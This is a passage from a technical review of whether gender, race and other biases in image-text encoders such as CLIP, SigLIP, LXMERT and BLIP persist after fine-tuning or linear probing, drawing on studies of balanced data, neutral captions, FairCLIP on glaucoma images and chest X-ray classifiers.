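|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69.4% of the time. After balancing, it still did so 65% of the time. If balancing throughout training reduces the association only this much, a short balanced stage at the end is unlikely to remove it.

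### Later encoders

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether more varied data would reduce bias without any balancing. They trained SigLIP models on one, ten or 100 billion different image-text pairs, repeating pairs where necessary so that each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total. The models matched 83% to 88% of random pictures more closely to "male" than to "female", and this share did not fall consistently as the data grew. Associations between gender and occupation did not weaken either.

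Balancing worked better in *SigLIP 2*, where Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) applied the filtering techniques of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues to a new family of encoders. They measured representation bias as the distance from an even split, so a score of 35% means the encoder matched 85% of random pictures with "man". They also measured a performance gap, the largest difference in zero-shot accuracy between household income levels on Dollar Street. The table compares both generations of encoders at the same image resolution.

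| Image encoder size | Representation bias, SigLIP | Representation bias, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Income gap, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights | 35.8% | 18.0% | 30.9 points | 30.6 points |
| 303 million weights | 34.8% | 6.6% | 32.0 points | 30.4 points |
| 400 million weights | 33.9% | 7.5% | 29.2 points | 28.1 points |

Representation bias fell by about half in the smallest of these encoders and by about four-fifths in the others, while the income gap hardly changed. SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives and a different mix of languages, so balancing may not explain the whole reduction. Tschannen and colleagues filtered the data to reduce association bias but did not report a measure of it. Developers who choose SigLIP 2 for its lower bias therefore have evidence of a clear reduction only in representation bias.

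The weaker result for the smallest encoder may be another effect of training order. Tschannen and colleagues attribute it to size, in line with earlier findings that larger models have less representation bias. But size made almost no difference to bias in the original SigLIP. Only the smallest SigLIP 2 encoders had a final stage, about 9% of their training, that used four billion further examples selected by a teacher model. If these examples were less balanced than the earlier data, this stage could have restored some of the bias. Nobody has tested this, and the stage's very low learning rate would have limited its effect.

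Neither of these studies repeated the experiment on data order. The closest recent evidence that associations persist comes from assistants and language models. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compared the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an assistant that processes images, with the version tuned to follow instructions. The two versions had about the same internal gender associations, so instruction tuning neither created nor removed them. But the base version had already trained on images and text together, so the comparison doesn't show how the encoder's bias changed when developers joined the encoder to the language model.

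*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports similar stability in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model. The model's score on a test of preference for stereotyped sentences stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 while it trained first on pairs of better and worse answers and then on tasks with checkable answers. In both models, the later training did not specifically target the associations.

### Why task fine-tuning may behave differently

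Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call the last 10% of training fine-tuning, but it is much larger than the fine-tuning most developers do. It comprised 100 million image-text pairs and about 6,100 weight updates. COCO, by comparison, has a little over 200,000 labelled images. A developer who fine-tunes on a few thousand pictures gives the encoder far less opportunity to change.

Continued contrastive training matches images with captions, many of which contain words such as "man", "woman" and "nurse", so balanced captions directly affect the links between them. Fine-tuning on object labels doesn't train those links directly and may change them only as a side effect, as it apparently did when Ranjit and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Open Images.

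Many adapted classifiers use only CLIP's image vectors, not its text encoder. If a final balanced stage reduces representation bias mainly by changing the text vectors for "man" and "woman", it would improve zero-shot use but might have little effect on these classifiers. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues didn't measure how much of the improvement came from each encoder. They found that balancing caused no significant change in CLIP's ability to recognise gender, which they consider desirable because a model should be able to distinguish "mother" from "father". A new classifier could therefore still learn to rely on gender if its training labels correlated with gender.

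Balanced data has reduced bias less reliably in task fine-tuning than in contrastive training. In the image-classification experiments of *SWiFT*, full fine-tuning on a balanced dataset made the classifier fairer in some cases and less fair in others. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, argues that such fixes are still trial and error because no theory predicts a model's bias from its training data.

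A change in an encoder's associations may also leave downstream results unchanged. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a study mainly of language models, notes that an internal bias score can change while downstream behaviour stays the same, for instance because the task offers stronger evidence than the stereotype does. Wang and colleagues measured gender bias in image-text encoders trained with different amounts of data, and built versions of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, on those encoders, both frozen and trainable. They tested the finished models only for accuracy, so their results don't show whether differences in the encoders' bias carried over.

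## Gender-neutral pre-training followed by fine-tuning on question answering and retrieval

In 2023, Cabello and colleagues altered the last stage of pre-training in several image-text models, fine-tuned the models on ordinary task data, and measured gender bias before and after fine-tuning. They concluded that "bias amplification in pretraining and after fine-tuning are independent." Their results show that one bias score can change without another changing, but they are weaker evidence about whether bias carries over to downstream tasks.

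### The models and the extra epoch

The study covers three families of models. LXMERT takes a list of objects from a separate object detector and combines it with the text in a joint network. ALBEF encodes the image and the text separately, aligns them with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, and then merges them in another network. BLIP also trains contrastively, but it can generate text too. All three are related to CLIP, though none is a version of it. LXMERT, which produced the largest changes, has no contrastive training.

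Cabello and colleagues started from five pre-trained models: LXMERT trained on 180,000 or three million images, ALBEF on four or 14 million, and BLIP on 129 million. They pre-trained each model for one more epoch (one pass through a dataset), replacing gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, such as "woman" with "person" and "sister" with "sibling". Because they expected an abrupt switch to make the models forget what they had learned, they gradually raised the probability of a neutral caption from 15% at the start of the epoch to 100% at the end. The captions came from COCO or from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They trained both ALBEF models on each dataset separately, which made seven neutral models in all.

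Gender-neutral pre-training changed the captions but not the pictures. A model no longer learns from the captions to associate the word "man" with skateboards, but it can still learn that people who look like men ride skateboards if the caption "a person on a skateboard" accompanies a picture of a man.

As a control, they also trained the original models for an extra epoch without replacing any words, to separate the effect of the wording from that of longer training. They then fine-tuned the models on four datasets, with no further attempt to reduce bias. VQAv2 and GQA contain questions about pictures. In NLVR2, the model judges whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of pictures. Flickr30K tests retrieval, which means finding the picture that matches a caption, and the reverse.

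### Bias amplification before fine-tuning

Cabello and colleagues measured pre-training bias with their fill-in test, in which a model predicts hidden gender words. They calculated bias amplification for the 100 nouns that occur most often with those words. A negative score means that the correlations are weaker in the model's predictions than in the data.

| Model and source of neutral captions | COCO test, before | COCO test, after | CC3M test, before | CC3M test, after |
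|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT (180,000 images), COCO | −0.0359 | −0.0008 | −0.0346 | −0.0062 |
| LXMERT (3 million images), CC3M | −0.0617 | −0.0014 | −0.0007 | −0.0002 |
| ALBEF (14 million images), COCO | −0.0742 | −0.0517 | −0.0182 | −0.0367 |
| ALBEF (14 million images), CC3M | −0.0742 | −0.0792 | −0.0182 | −0.0570 |

The scores of both LXMERT models rose from below zero to almost zero. The models had underrepresented the link between gender and objects, and after the neutral epoch they reproduced it almost exactly. By this measure, the extra training made them reflect the data's bias more closely, which is odd for a bias mitigation method. Cabello and colleagues acknowledge this but still describe the results as mitigation.

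The scoring may explain part of the change. Cabello and colleagues accepted a neutral word as correct for any picture when they calculated precision and recall. If the amplification score follows the same rule, a model that always answered "person" would show zero amplification. The smaller LXMERT did choose neutral words more often, about 37% of the time instead of 20%.

ALBEF showed no consistent pattern. Across both model sizes, both sources of neutral captions and both test sets, the score moved towards zero in four of the eight comparisons and away from zero in the other four.

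### Bias amplification after fine-tuning

For the fine-tuned models, Cabello and colleagues measured how a person's gender influenced the answer to a question. They inferred gender from the question's wording and excluded questions with numerical or yes/no answers. The amplification scores were mostly negative for both original and neutral models, and neutral pre-training had no consistent effect. On GQA, for example, amplification fell in the larger ALBEF after training on neutral COCO captions but rose in BLIP.

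Those two results come from single runs, so they could be noise. The evidence for LXMERT is stronger because Cabello and colleagues fine-tuned each version six times with different random seeds. The table gives the results for the smaller LXMERT on VQAv2, with standard deviations.

| Questions about | Original model | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.0311 ± 0.0057 | −0.0301 ± 0.0031 |
| Women | −0.0497 ± 0.0053 | −0.0538 ± 0.0034 |
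| People of unstated gender | +0.0020 ± 0.0030 | +0.0007 ± 0.0014 |

None of these differences is larger than the run-to-run variation, and the larger LXMERT gave similar results. With six runs per version, a true change of more than about 0.01 on VQAv2 is unlikely for any group. This is the study's strongest evidence that the neutral epoch left downstream amplification unchanged, but it comes from only one neutral checkpoint for each LXMERT model, because only the fine-tuning was repeated.

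### Which performance gaps narrowed

Cabello and colleagues also compared accuracy for the male, female and neutral groups. They defined the performance gap as the difference between the best and worst group, and report that neutral pre-training narrowed it on VQAv2 and on retrieval. Their appendix gives results for each of the seven neutral models, and I have counted these results below by direction of change.

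| Task | Gap narrowed | No change | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| GQA | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| NLVR2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Flickr30K, finding pictures | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Flickr30K, finding captions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The changes on VQAv2 were tiny for ALBEF and BLIP, at most 0.2 points. Only LXMERT's were substantial.

| LXMERT on VQAv2 | Male | Female | Neutral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 images, original | 77.5 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 4.8 |
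| 180,000 images, neutral | 79.6 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 million images, original | 68.4 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 million images, neutral | 70.3 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 2.4 |

The study's main text reports a 4.5-point improvement for the smaller model, but these figures give 3.3 points. The same passage lists VQAv2 among the tasks where LXMERT's gap grew slightly, which the figures contradict.

More importantly, the gap between men and women grew from 1.2 to 1.5 points in the smaller model and from 1.9 to 2.4 in the larger one. The improvement came mainly from questions with neutral wording, such as those about a "person", where accuracy rose by 6.6 and 7.7 points, compared with only about two points on gendered questions. The most likely explanation is that the models had just been trained on captions full of neutral words. The gain is useful, but it has more to do with how a question is phrased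 than with how well the model works for women and men.

Cabello and colleagues could have used the control epoch to test this explanation, but they don't report performance gaps for that epoch. They report that the smaller LXMERT's higher overall accuracy came mainly from longer training, regardless of how the captions were worded.

In retrieval, too, results were always worst for the neutral group and best for women. The larger LXMERT's gap in finding pictures fell from 8.2 to 5.0 points only because accuracy dropped for every group, and most for women (from 59.4% to 52.3%). Some other changes were tiny, such as the 0.3-point increase in BLIP's gap in finding captions, which equals one of the 336 pictures in the neutral group. NLVR2 has only 91 sentences about men and 99 about women, so a single answer changes either group's accuracy by about a point.

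Gender-neutral pre-training had little effect on overall accuracy in question answering, with changes between −1.1 and +1.3 points. However, the larger LXMERT lost 4.2 points in image retrieval, and most models lost accuracy on NLVR2. One version of ALBEF fell from 82.4% to 52.3% on NLVR2, close to chance, and 15 attempts with different seeds did not fix it. Cabello and colleagues could not explain the failure, though they had seen similar instability when fine-tuning the original LXMERT.

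### How a gap can close while amplification stays the same

A performance gap can shrink while bias amplification stays the same. Amplification depends on how often a model gives each answer for each group, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose a model labels people as holding either a phone or a racket. Of 100 women, 60 hold phones and 40 hold rackets, and for 100 men the numbers are reversed. The model labels every man correctly, but it mislabels ten of the women's phones as rackets and ten of their rackets as phones. It still labels 60 women as holding phones, so amplification is zero, but accuracy is 80% for women and 100% for men. If further training removes those 20 errors, the accuracy gap disappears and amplification remains zero.

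Research on text models supports the same conclusion. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) found no correlation between measures of association bias and measures of fairness across the most widely used language models.

### Are the two stages independent?

Cabello and colleagues claim that bias before fine-tuning and bias after it are independent, but they measured the two differently. They measured how objects influence the predicted gender before fine-tuning, and how gender influences the predicted answer afterward. A model can be biased in one direction and not the other, so the two scores could differ even if fine-tuning changed none of the model's biases.

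The intervention also acted mainly on the first direction. It trained the models to produce "person" where they might have produced "man", but it did not change the images or the objects in them. A model's tendency to predict a skateboard when the image shows a man may not have changed, in which case there was no reduction to carry over. Measuring the influence of gender on predicted objects before fine-tuning would have shown whether this tendency had changed.

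Another problem with LXMERT's GQA results is that the smaller model's pre-training data included the validation questions on which Cabello and colleagues measured bias. The model scored about 84% to 85% on these questions for every group, compared with 59.4% on the separate test set. Because it had already seen the questions, its scores on them are weak evidence of how fine-tuning affects bias.

Making a model's vocabulary more neutral did not detectably change how gender affected LXMERT's answers on VQAv2. This fits Steed and colleagues' results for text models, where shallow changes before fine-tuning had little effect on occupation classification. A deeper change to the encoder might still carry over.

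### Searches that mention no gender

Retrieval shows downstream bias more directly, because a caption that mentions no gender gives no reason to favour pictures of men or women. When Cabello and colleagues searched Flickr30K with such captions, the fine-tuned models mostly returned pictures from the neutral group. The rest included about twice as many pictures of men as of women, however biased the model had been before fine-tuning.

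Much of that imbalance was already in the collection, which holds 345 pictures labelled male and 207 labelled female. A random draw from these would be 62.5% male on average. About 67% of the gendered pictures in the results were male, so the models added only four or five percentage points. Some of this excess may be correct retrievals, since a picture with a neutral caption can be labelled male because of its other captions.

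Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, measure gender skew in image search. For each search, they subtract the number of women from the number of men in the top ten results and divide by the total of the two, then average over all searches. Two men for every woman gives a score of 0.33, and the collection that Cabello and colleagues searched would score 0.25. On Flickr30K, CLIP scored 0.36 without fine-tuning, while SCAN, an older retrieval model that Wang and colleagues trained on Flickr30K, scored 0.40. A model can therefore acquire a skew as strong as CLIP's without pre-training on hundreds of millions of web captions.

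Imbalance in the collection is an even bigger problem on COCO, whose validation set has 1,275 pictures labelled male and 539 labelled female, according to *Balancing the Picture* (2023). A random draw from those pictures would score 0.41 even with no bias in the model.

### A study that reached the opposite conclusion

Ruggeri and Nozza (2023) conclude in *A Multi-dimensional study on Bias in Vision-Language models* that pre-trained models contain biases that persist in downstream tasks. They, too, measured bias at both stages, but with different tests and mostly on different models.

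To test the pre-trained models, they showed ViLT and VisualBERT photographs of faces alongside unfinished sentences such as "Somebody dreams of being a", then counted how many of the suggested words appear in a dictionary of offensive terms. Offensive words made up 5.3% of ViLT's top five suggestions and 4.3% of VisualBERT's. Differences between groups were modest. Among ViLT's top 20 suggestions, 4.7% were offensive for women and 4.4% for men, while VisualBERT's rates were nearly equal.

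For the downstream stage, they tested BLIP, OFA, ViLT and NLX-GPT, all fine-tuned to answer questions. They asked questions such as "Does this person like algebra?" about pairs of concepts, including mathematics versus arts and career versus family. For each photograph, they subtracted the average probability of "yes" for one concept from the average for the other. They then averaged these differences within each group, took the absolute value, and averaged the results over groups and pairs of concepts.

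This score does not measure how differently a model treats the groups. If a model's "yes" probability is 0.5 higher for career than for family, for men and women alike, it scores 50% even though it treats both the same. A model with a difference of 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women also scores 50%.

BLIP scored 51.5% for gender, ethnicity and age alike, and NLX-GPT scored 6.2% for all three. On a balanced set of photographs, the formula gives identical scores whenever all groups lean towards the same concept in each pair, however much the groups differ. BLIP's high score therefore mainly reflects which concepts it answers "yes" to. OFA and ViLT scored higher for age than for gender or ethnicity, which suggests that some age groups leaned in opposite directions.

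Ruggeri and Nozza also compared the groups directly. On average, the models associated men more with careers and women more with family, consistent with stereotype. But they also associated men with arts and women with mathematics, the reverse of the stereotype. The study reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

Even a perfect test of the fine-tuned models would not show that their bias came from pre-training, because ViLT is the only model tested at both stages, and offensive completions and stereotyped answers are different faults. Ruggeri and Nozza suggest that BLIP's high score may come from its question-answering data, since earlier research had found many biased examples in those datasets.

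### Debiasing first, then fine-tuning as usual

A direct test of transfer would need the same bias measure before and after fine-tuning, as well as an untreated copy for comparison. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022) carried out most of such a test in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They also measured bias from gender to activity, a direction that Cabello and colleagues did not measure before fine-tuning.

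"Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models" measures gender bias by how much a model's probability for a hidden caption word, such as "shopping", changes when the gender in an image-text pair is swapped. The swap replaces the gendered word in the caption and makes small changes to the image's pixels that cause the model to perceive a woman as a man, or the reverse. To reduce the bias, the paper pre-trains a model of ALBEF's design with a penalty on any difference between its predictions for the original and altered pairs. The average effect of gender fell from 13.0% to 7.0% for activities and from 14.8% to 7.7% for occupations. Training and testing used the same kind of alteration, so some of the reduction may be specific to it.

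Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model and an untreated one on Flickr30K and COCO retrieval, with no further mitigation. The treated model performed about as well as the untreated one. On Flickr30K, both ranked the right caption first for 90.8% of pictures. The treated model ranked the right picture first for 78.9% of captions, compared with 79.4% for the untreated model. But Zhang and colleagues measured only retrieval accuracy after fine-tuning, not bias, so it is unclear whether the treatment still reduced bias.

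Most later work on CLIP has not fine-tuned the model on downstream tasks. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024), Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues repainted only the visible skin of people in photographs to create male and female versions with the same clothes and background. Training CLIP further on these pictures reduced several measures of gender bias. The researchers deliberately tested the result only in zero-shot use, because biases in a task's own data could have obscured the effect. This makes sense for evaluating an encoder, but it doesn't show whether the reduction would last after fine-tuning on a task. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) likewise reports retrieval and zero-shot recognition results for a debiased CLIP without fine-tuning it on those tasks.

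The closest evidence on whether debiasing survives ordinary training is still a two-stage experiment by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in which a short final stage on the original data could bring representation bias back. However, that stage was further contrastive training, not question answering or retrieval. Ramos and colleagues propose that an encoder's bias might not matter much in systems that attach CLIP to a language model, because training on the task makes the systems' internal representations converge, whichever CLIP model they started from.

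## Linear probes on frozen encoders, in face and medical images

A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, so it is the simplest way to look for inherited bias. Some researchers test whether a probe can predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from the encoder's features. Others train a probe for a useful task, such as detecting a disease, and compare its results across demographic groups.

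A readable attribute need not affect the task. In the painting example, a probe trained on balanced labels ignored gender.

Unequal results between groups on a task may come from what the encoder learned in pre-training, but the disease may also be harder to see in one group, or that group's labels may be less accurate. A useful control is to train a network of the same design on the task from random weights. If it produces the same gap, the task data alone can explain it.

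### Gender, race and age on FairFace

In 2021, Radford and colleagues trained probes on CLIP to predict the race, gender and age labels in FairFace. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a network that had no text encoder and had learned to predict hashtags from Instagram pictures. The table shows each method's accuracy in predicting the gender labels.

| FairFace category | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | Instagram network, linear probe |
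|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.7% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| White | 95.9% | 96.5% | 93.2% |
| Indian | 98.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Latino | 97.5% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 98.0% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 96.3% | 97.3% | 93.4% |
| East Asian | 96.6% | 97.1% | 93.9% |

The CLIP probe's best and worst categories were 1.9 points apart, against 4.3 points for the Instagram network. The CLIP probe did worst on white faces, while the Instagram network's probe did worst on Black faces. Both probes learned from the same labelled faces, so the task data alone can't explain these differences. But the two encoders differ in both design and training data, and neither had a version trained only on FairFace, so the comparison doesn't show which part of pre-training mattered.

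A probe nearly closed CLIP's zero-shot gap on age, as it had on race. Zero-shot CLIP chose the right age band for 57.1% of white faces and 54.3% of other faces. With a probe, it did so for 63.8% and 63.1%.

Radford and colleagues warn that higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups need not mean less harm. For example, a company could cite good accuracy on underrepresented groups to justify using facial recognition, then deploy it in ways that affect some groups more than others.

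### Glaucoma detection with CLIP and BLIP-2

Medical images allow a more practical test, because the probe predicts a disease instead of the protected attribute. *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Harvard-FairVLMed dataset for this purpose. It contains one retinal image and one clinical note for each of 10,000 patients who received glaucoma care at a Boston eye hospital between 2015 and 2022. The glaucoma labels come from a separate visual field test, which makes them more reliable than labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports, as in many chest X-ray collections.

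The dataset includes 7,690 white, 1,491 Black and 819 Asian patients. Only 4.0% are Hispanic, 1.7% prefer to speak Spanish, and 0.8% prefer a language other than English or Spanish. If the 2,000-patient test set has the same proportions, it contains about 80 Hispanic patients, 34 patients who prefer Spanish and 16 who prefer another language.

Luo and colleagues fitted probes to CLIP and to BLIP-2, which trains a connector to extract features from a frozen CLIP image encoder. They tested both models as released and after further training on the dataset's pairs of images and notes. Both models had learned from text, and the study included no network trained from scratch.

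Further training raised the CLIP probe's AUC from 77.3% to 80.3%, with gains for every racial group. The gap between Asian patients, who had the highest AUC, and Black patients, who had the lowest, grew slightly, from 6.1 to 6.5 points. Luo and colleagues noticed that Asian, male and Spanish-speaking patients had the best results although each group was a minority in the data. They suggest that pre-training could be partly responsible, but differences between the patients or their images could also produce this pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with a model that lacks the pre-training.

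Bakker and colleagues repeated the experiment three times for each model. The table gives their results in percentage points, with standard deviations. Lower is better for the first two measures and higher for the third.

| Measure and attribute | CLIP | CLIP, fine-tuned | BLIP-2 | BLIP-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference, race | 5.56 ± 0.76 | 2.60 ± 1.24 | 9.59 ± 0.64 | 4.04 ± 1.52 |
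| Demographic parity difference, gender | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 1.56 ± 1.57 | 0.23 ± 0.14 | 2.38 ± 0.46 |
| Demographic parity difference, ethnicity | 18.40 ± 1.67 | 13.62 ± 1.96 | 7.76 ± 2.12 | 14.39 ± 2.91 |
| Demographic parity difference, language | 21.36 ± 3.89 | 9.69 ± 3.55 | 23.63 ± 0.14 | 12.77 ± 1.72 |
| Equalized odds difference, race | 9.22 ± 0.94 | 10.16 ± 3.79 | 11.13 ± 1.11 | 11.59 ± 1.34 |
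| Equalized odds difference, gender | 4.15 ± 0.26 | 6.54 ± 1.27 | 4.26 ± 0.94 | 8.29 ± 0.51 |
| Equalized odds difference, ethnicity | 20.35 ± 1.89 | 17.88 ± 1.07 | 13.66 ± 3.41 | 19.04 ± 5.07 |
| Equalized odds difference, language | 28.53 ± 8.84 | 22.58 ± 7.01 | 18.77 ± 0.95 | 20.26 ± 2.26 |
| Equity-scaled AUC, race | 71.42 ± 0.40 | 75.67 ± 4.03 | 68.21 ± 0.28 | 71.91 ± 1.87 |
| Equity-scaled AUC, gender | 71.72 ± 0.08 | 74.83 ± 2.24 | 68.64 ± 0.07 | 73.52 ± 1.57 |
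| Equity-scaled AUC, ethnicity | 71.19 ± 0.34 | 73.00 ± 4.60 | 67.60 ± 0.11 | 74.41 ± 2.88 |
| Equity-scaled AUC, language | 71.77 ± 0.16 | 69.12 ± 1.81 | 70.08 ± 0.56 | 68.48 ± 1.47 |

Fine-tuning CLIP improved the demographic parity and equalized odds differences for ethnicity and language but worsened both for gender. For BLIP-2, fine-tuning worsened six of the eight figures for these measures. Fine-tuning raised the equity-scaled AUC for every attribute except language, but much of that gain reflects higher overall accuracy.

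The results also varied a lot between runs. CLIP's overall AUC rose by 2.5 points on average, but the standard deviation after fine-tuning was 2.9 points. The standard deviation in the original study was 0.08, possibly because Luo and colleagues repeated the probe but not the fine-tuning before it. Bakker and colleagues conclude that their results only weakly support the claim that fine-tuning CLIP on these data reduces its biases.

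Different gaps shrank in the two studies. The gap between Asian and Black patients grew slightly in the original but fell from 6.7 to 3.8 points in the reproduction. The gap between non-Hispanic and Hispanic patients fell from 7.8 to 5.2 points in the original but grew from 7.4 to 8.3 in the reproduction. In both studies, fine-tuning CLIP lowered the AUC by about eight points for patients who prefer a language other than English or Spanish, but that result is based on roughly 16 people.

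BLIP-2's results also show that a probe measures only the features that reach it, which may be less than the encoder contains. Training the connector raised the probe's AUC from 73.2% to 78.8% while the image encoder stayed frozen, so the encoder must already have extracted useful information about glaucoma that the original connector did not pass on.

Luo and colleagues also replaced the frozen CLIP encoder inside BLIP-2 with PMC-CLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, and kept the task data the same. The AUC rose from 74.6% to 77.1% for Black patients and from 82.9% to 83.3% for Asian patients, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by about two points. But the demographic parity difference rose from 6.3 to 8.1 points for race and from 0.7 to 3.7 for gender. Swapping the encoder is a good way to test for transfer, but these results have no standard deviations, and changes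 of this size could be random variation.

### How large a gap can arise by chance

Both glaucoma studies report standard deviations across repeated training runs, all tested on the same patients. These don't measure how much the gaps between groups would change with different test patients, which matters when groups are small.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, used a similar collection of retinal images from Harvard. They fitted logistic regression to frozen features from eight public encoders, three of them trained with text, then repeatedly resampled the 3,000 test patients. None of the differences in AUC by race, ethnicity or sex was significant. The AUC gap between the best and worst racial groups typically had to exceed about 7.7 points to be significant, even before correcting for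 testing many models.

The gaps of six to seven points between Asian and Black patients with the original CLIP are below that threshold and come from a smaller test set, so they may be partly or wholly due to chance. The same ranking of groups appears in model after model, but this adds little evidence because every model was tested on the same patients.

### The FairCLIP objective

Luo and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce bias while training CLIP on medical pairs. Their method, FairCLIP, looks at how closely each image matches its own note and encourages these similarities to have the same distribution in every group. If P is the distribution in a batch of training examples and Pₐ the distribution for group a, the penalty is

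loss = CLIP loss + λ × Σₐ d(P, Pₐ).

The distance d is the Sinkhorn distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The weight λ was 10⁻⁷.

If the average similarity between image and note is 0.30 for white patients and 0.25 for Black patients, the penalty pushes the two groups' averages and spreads closer together. A zero-shot diagnosis, however, depends on whether the image is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma". Error rates for that choice can therefore remain unequal even when images match their own notes equally well in both groups.

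FairCLIP's original results were already mixed. In zero-shot use, it reduced the demographic parity difference for race from 15.4 to 6.1 points in a smaller version of CLIP, and overall AUC rose from 67.8% to 70.2%. In the larger version, AUC also rose, but the demographic parity and equalized odds differences grew for all four attributes.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP and FairCLIP end to end, which comes closer to testing whether the benefit of an upstream intervention survives further training. Across two model sizes and four attributes, FairCLIP had a higher equity-scaled AUC than CLIP in all eight cases and a lower equalized odds difference in six, but a higher demographic parity difference in six. For race in the smaller model, the demographic parity difference was 11.4 points with FairCLIP and 5.9 with CLIP. Most of the differences between CLIP and FairCLIP were small compared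 with the variation between runs.

Bakker and colleagues then found that the published code did not match the published method. The code divided each group's similarities by their sum before computing the distance. It also used the wrong similarities. If M is the table of similarities between images and notes, the method calls for the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ, which compares image i with its own note. The code instead computed

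Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ²,

which depends on how image i matches every note in the batch. The code also chose the best version of each model by its results on the test set, which can make a method look better than it is.

A replication of FairCLIP's zero-shot experiments used the official code but selected models on separate validation data. In the smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an AUC of 70.1%, while FairCLIP gave between 64.2% and 66.3%, depending on the attribute its penalty targeted. FairCLIP had lower demographic parity differences for ethnicity and language but higher ones for race and gender.

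The penalty did reduce the Sinkhorn distance, as intended. With the official code, the distance for Black patients averaged about 12,200 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31 after FairCLIP training on race. However, diagnosis did not become fairer. The demographic parity difference for race was smaller in the model that targeted language (6.8 points) than in the model that targeted race (11.8 points).

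Even with corrected code, the method only roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning when it targeted gender or language, and its AUC fell to 59.5% for race and 62.2% for ethnicity. Bakker and colleagues had chosen its settings using gender, which may have worsened the results for the other attributes. A test on FairFace also showed no clear benefit.

This failure is weak evidence about whether bias transfers, because FairCLIP did not reliably reduce bias in the first place. It does show that an encoder's similarities can become more equal across groups without its decisions becoming more equal. Later methods have built on FairCLIP, including one that gives less weight to poorly matched images and notes. *FairEnc* says that another successor, FairMoE, does not guarantee fairer results either.

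### Chest X-ray gaps that barely depend on the encoder

Lotfinia and colleagues also studied chest X-rays. They trained classifiers for 13 findings, such as pneumonia, on nine frozen public encoders. Of these, only CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BiomedCLIP had been trained with text. Each classifier used one decision threshold for all patients.

A single threshold can produce unequal errors even if a classifier ranks patients equally well within each group. Suppose its scores rise by 0.1 for everyone in one group. The order of patients within that group stays the same, so the group's AUC does too. But more of the group's healthy patients now score above the threshold, and fewer of its sick patients score below it.

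Lotfinia and colleagues found something similar when they tested for racial differences at two hospitals separately. None of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. At one hospital, however, 107 had a significant difference in false positive rates, with a median gap of 12 points between the highest and lowest groups. At the other, 54 did, with a median gap of 6 points.

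Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the classifiers typically raised a false alarm for 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of white patients' X-rays. They detected 50% of real findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

To find out whether pre-training caused these differences, Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders on chest X-rays, all starting from DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder trained without text. Some learned to match X-rays with reports, some from disease labels, and others from the images alone. The researchers also varied the racial balance of the images and the demographic information in the reports, and added a frozen encoder with random weights. The table shows the typical racial difference in false positive rates, averaged over the two hospitals.

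| Frozen encoder | Median difference |
|---|---|
| Nine public encoders | 9.2 points |
| Further training on the original mix of patients | 8.9 points |
| Further training on racially balanced images | 9.6 points |
| Further training with sex, race and age removed from reports | 9.2 points |
| Further training with sex, race and age added to reports | 10.2 points |
| Random weights, no pre-training | 9.3 points |

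An untrained encoder produced about the same gap as encoders trained on millions of images. The simplest explanation is that most of the gap comes from the patients, their images, the labels or the threshold shared by all groups, and little from biases learned in pre-training. If so, setting a separate threshold for each group might help more than replacing the encoder, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

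The random encoder is an imperfect control because its weights stayed frozen, so it never learned features for the task as a network trained from scratch would. Even if its gap is the same size as a well-trained encoder's, the two gaps could have different causes. The racially balanced images came only in a later stage of DINOv3's training, so they could not remove everything the model had already learned.

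The study also does not show that the encoders ranked patients equally well in every group. In the first hospital, the median racial difference in AUC was 6.0 points, and a difference typically had to exceed 8.2 points to be significant. Age differences in AUC were clearer, and were significant within hospitals for 64 of the 117 classifiers.

With patients from both hospitals combined, 40 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC, but none did within either hospital. The combined result is misleading because the hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

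### Testing whether a classifier uses what it can read

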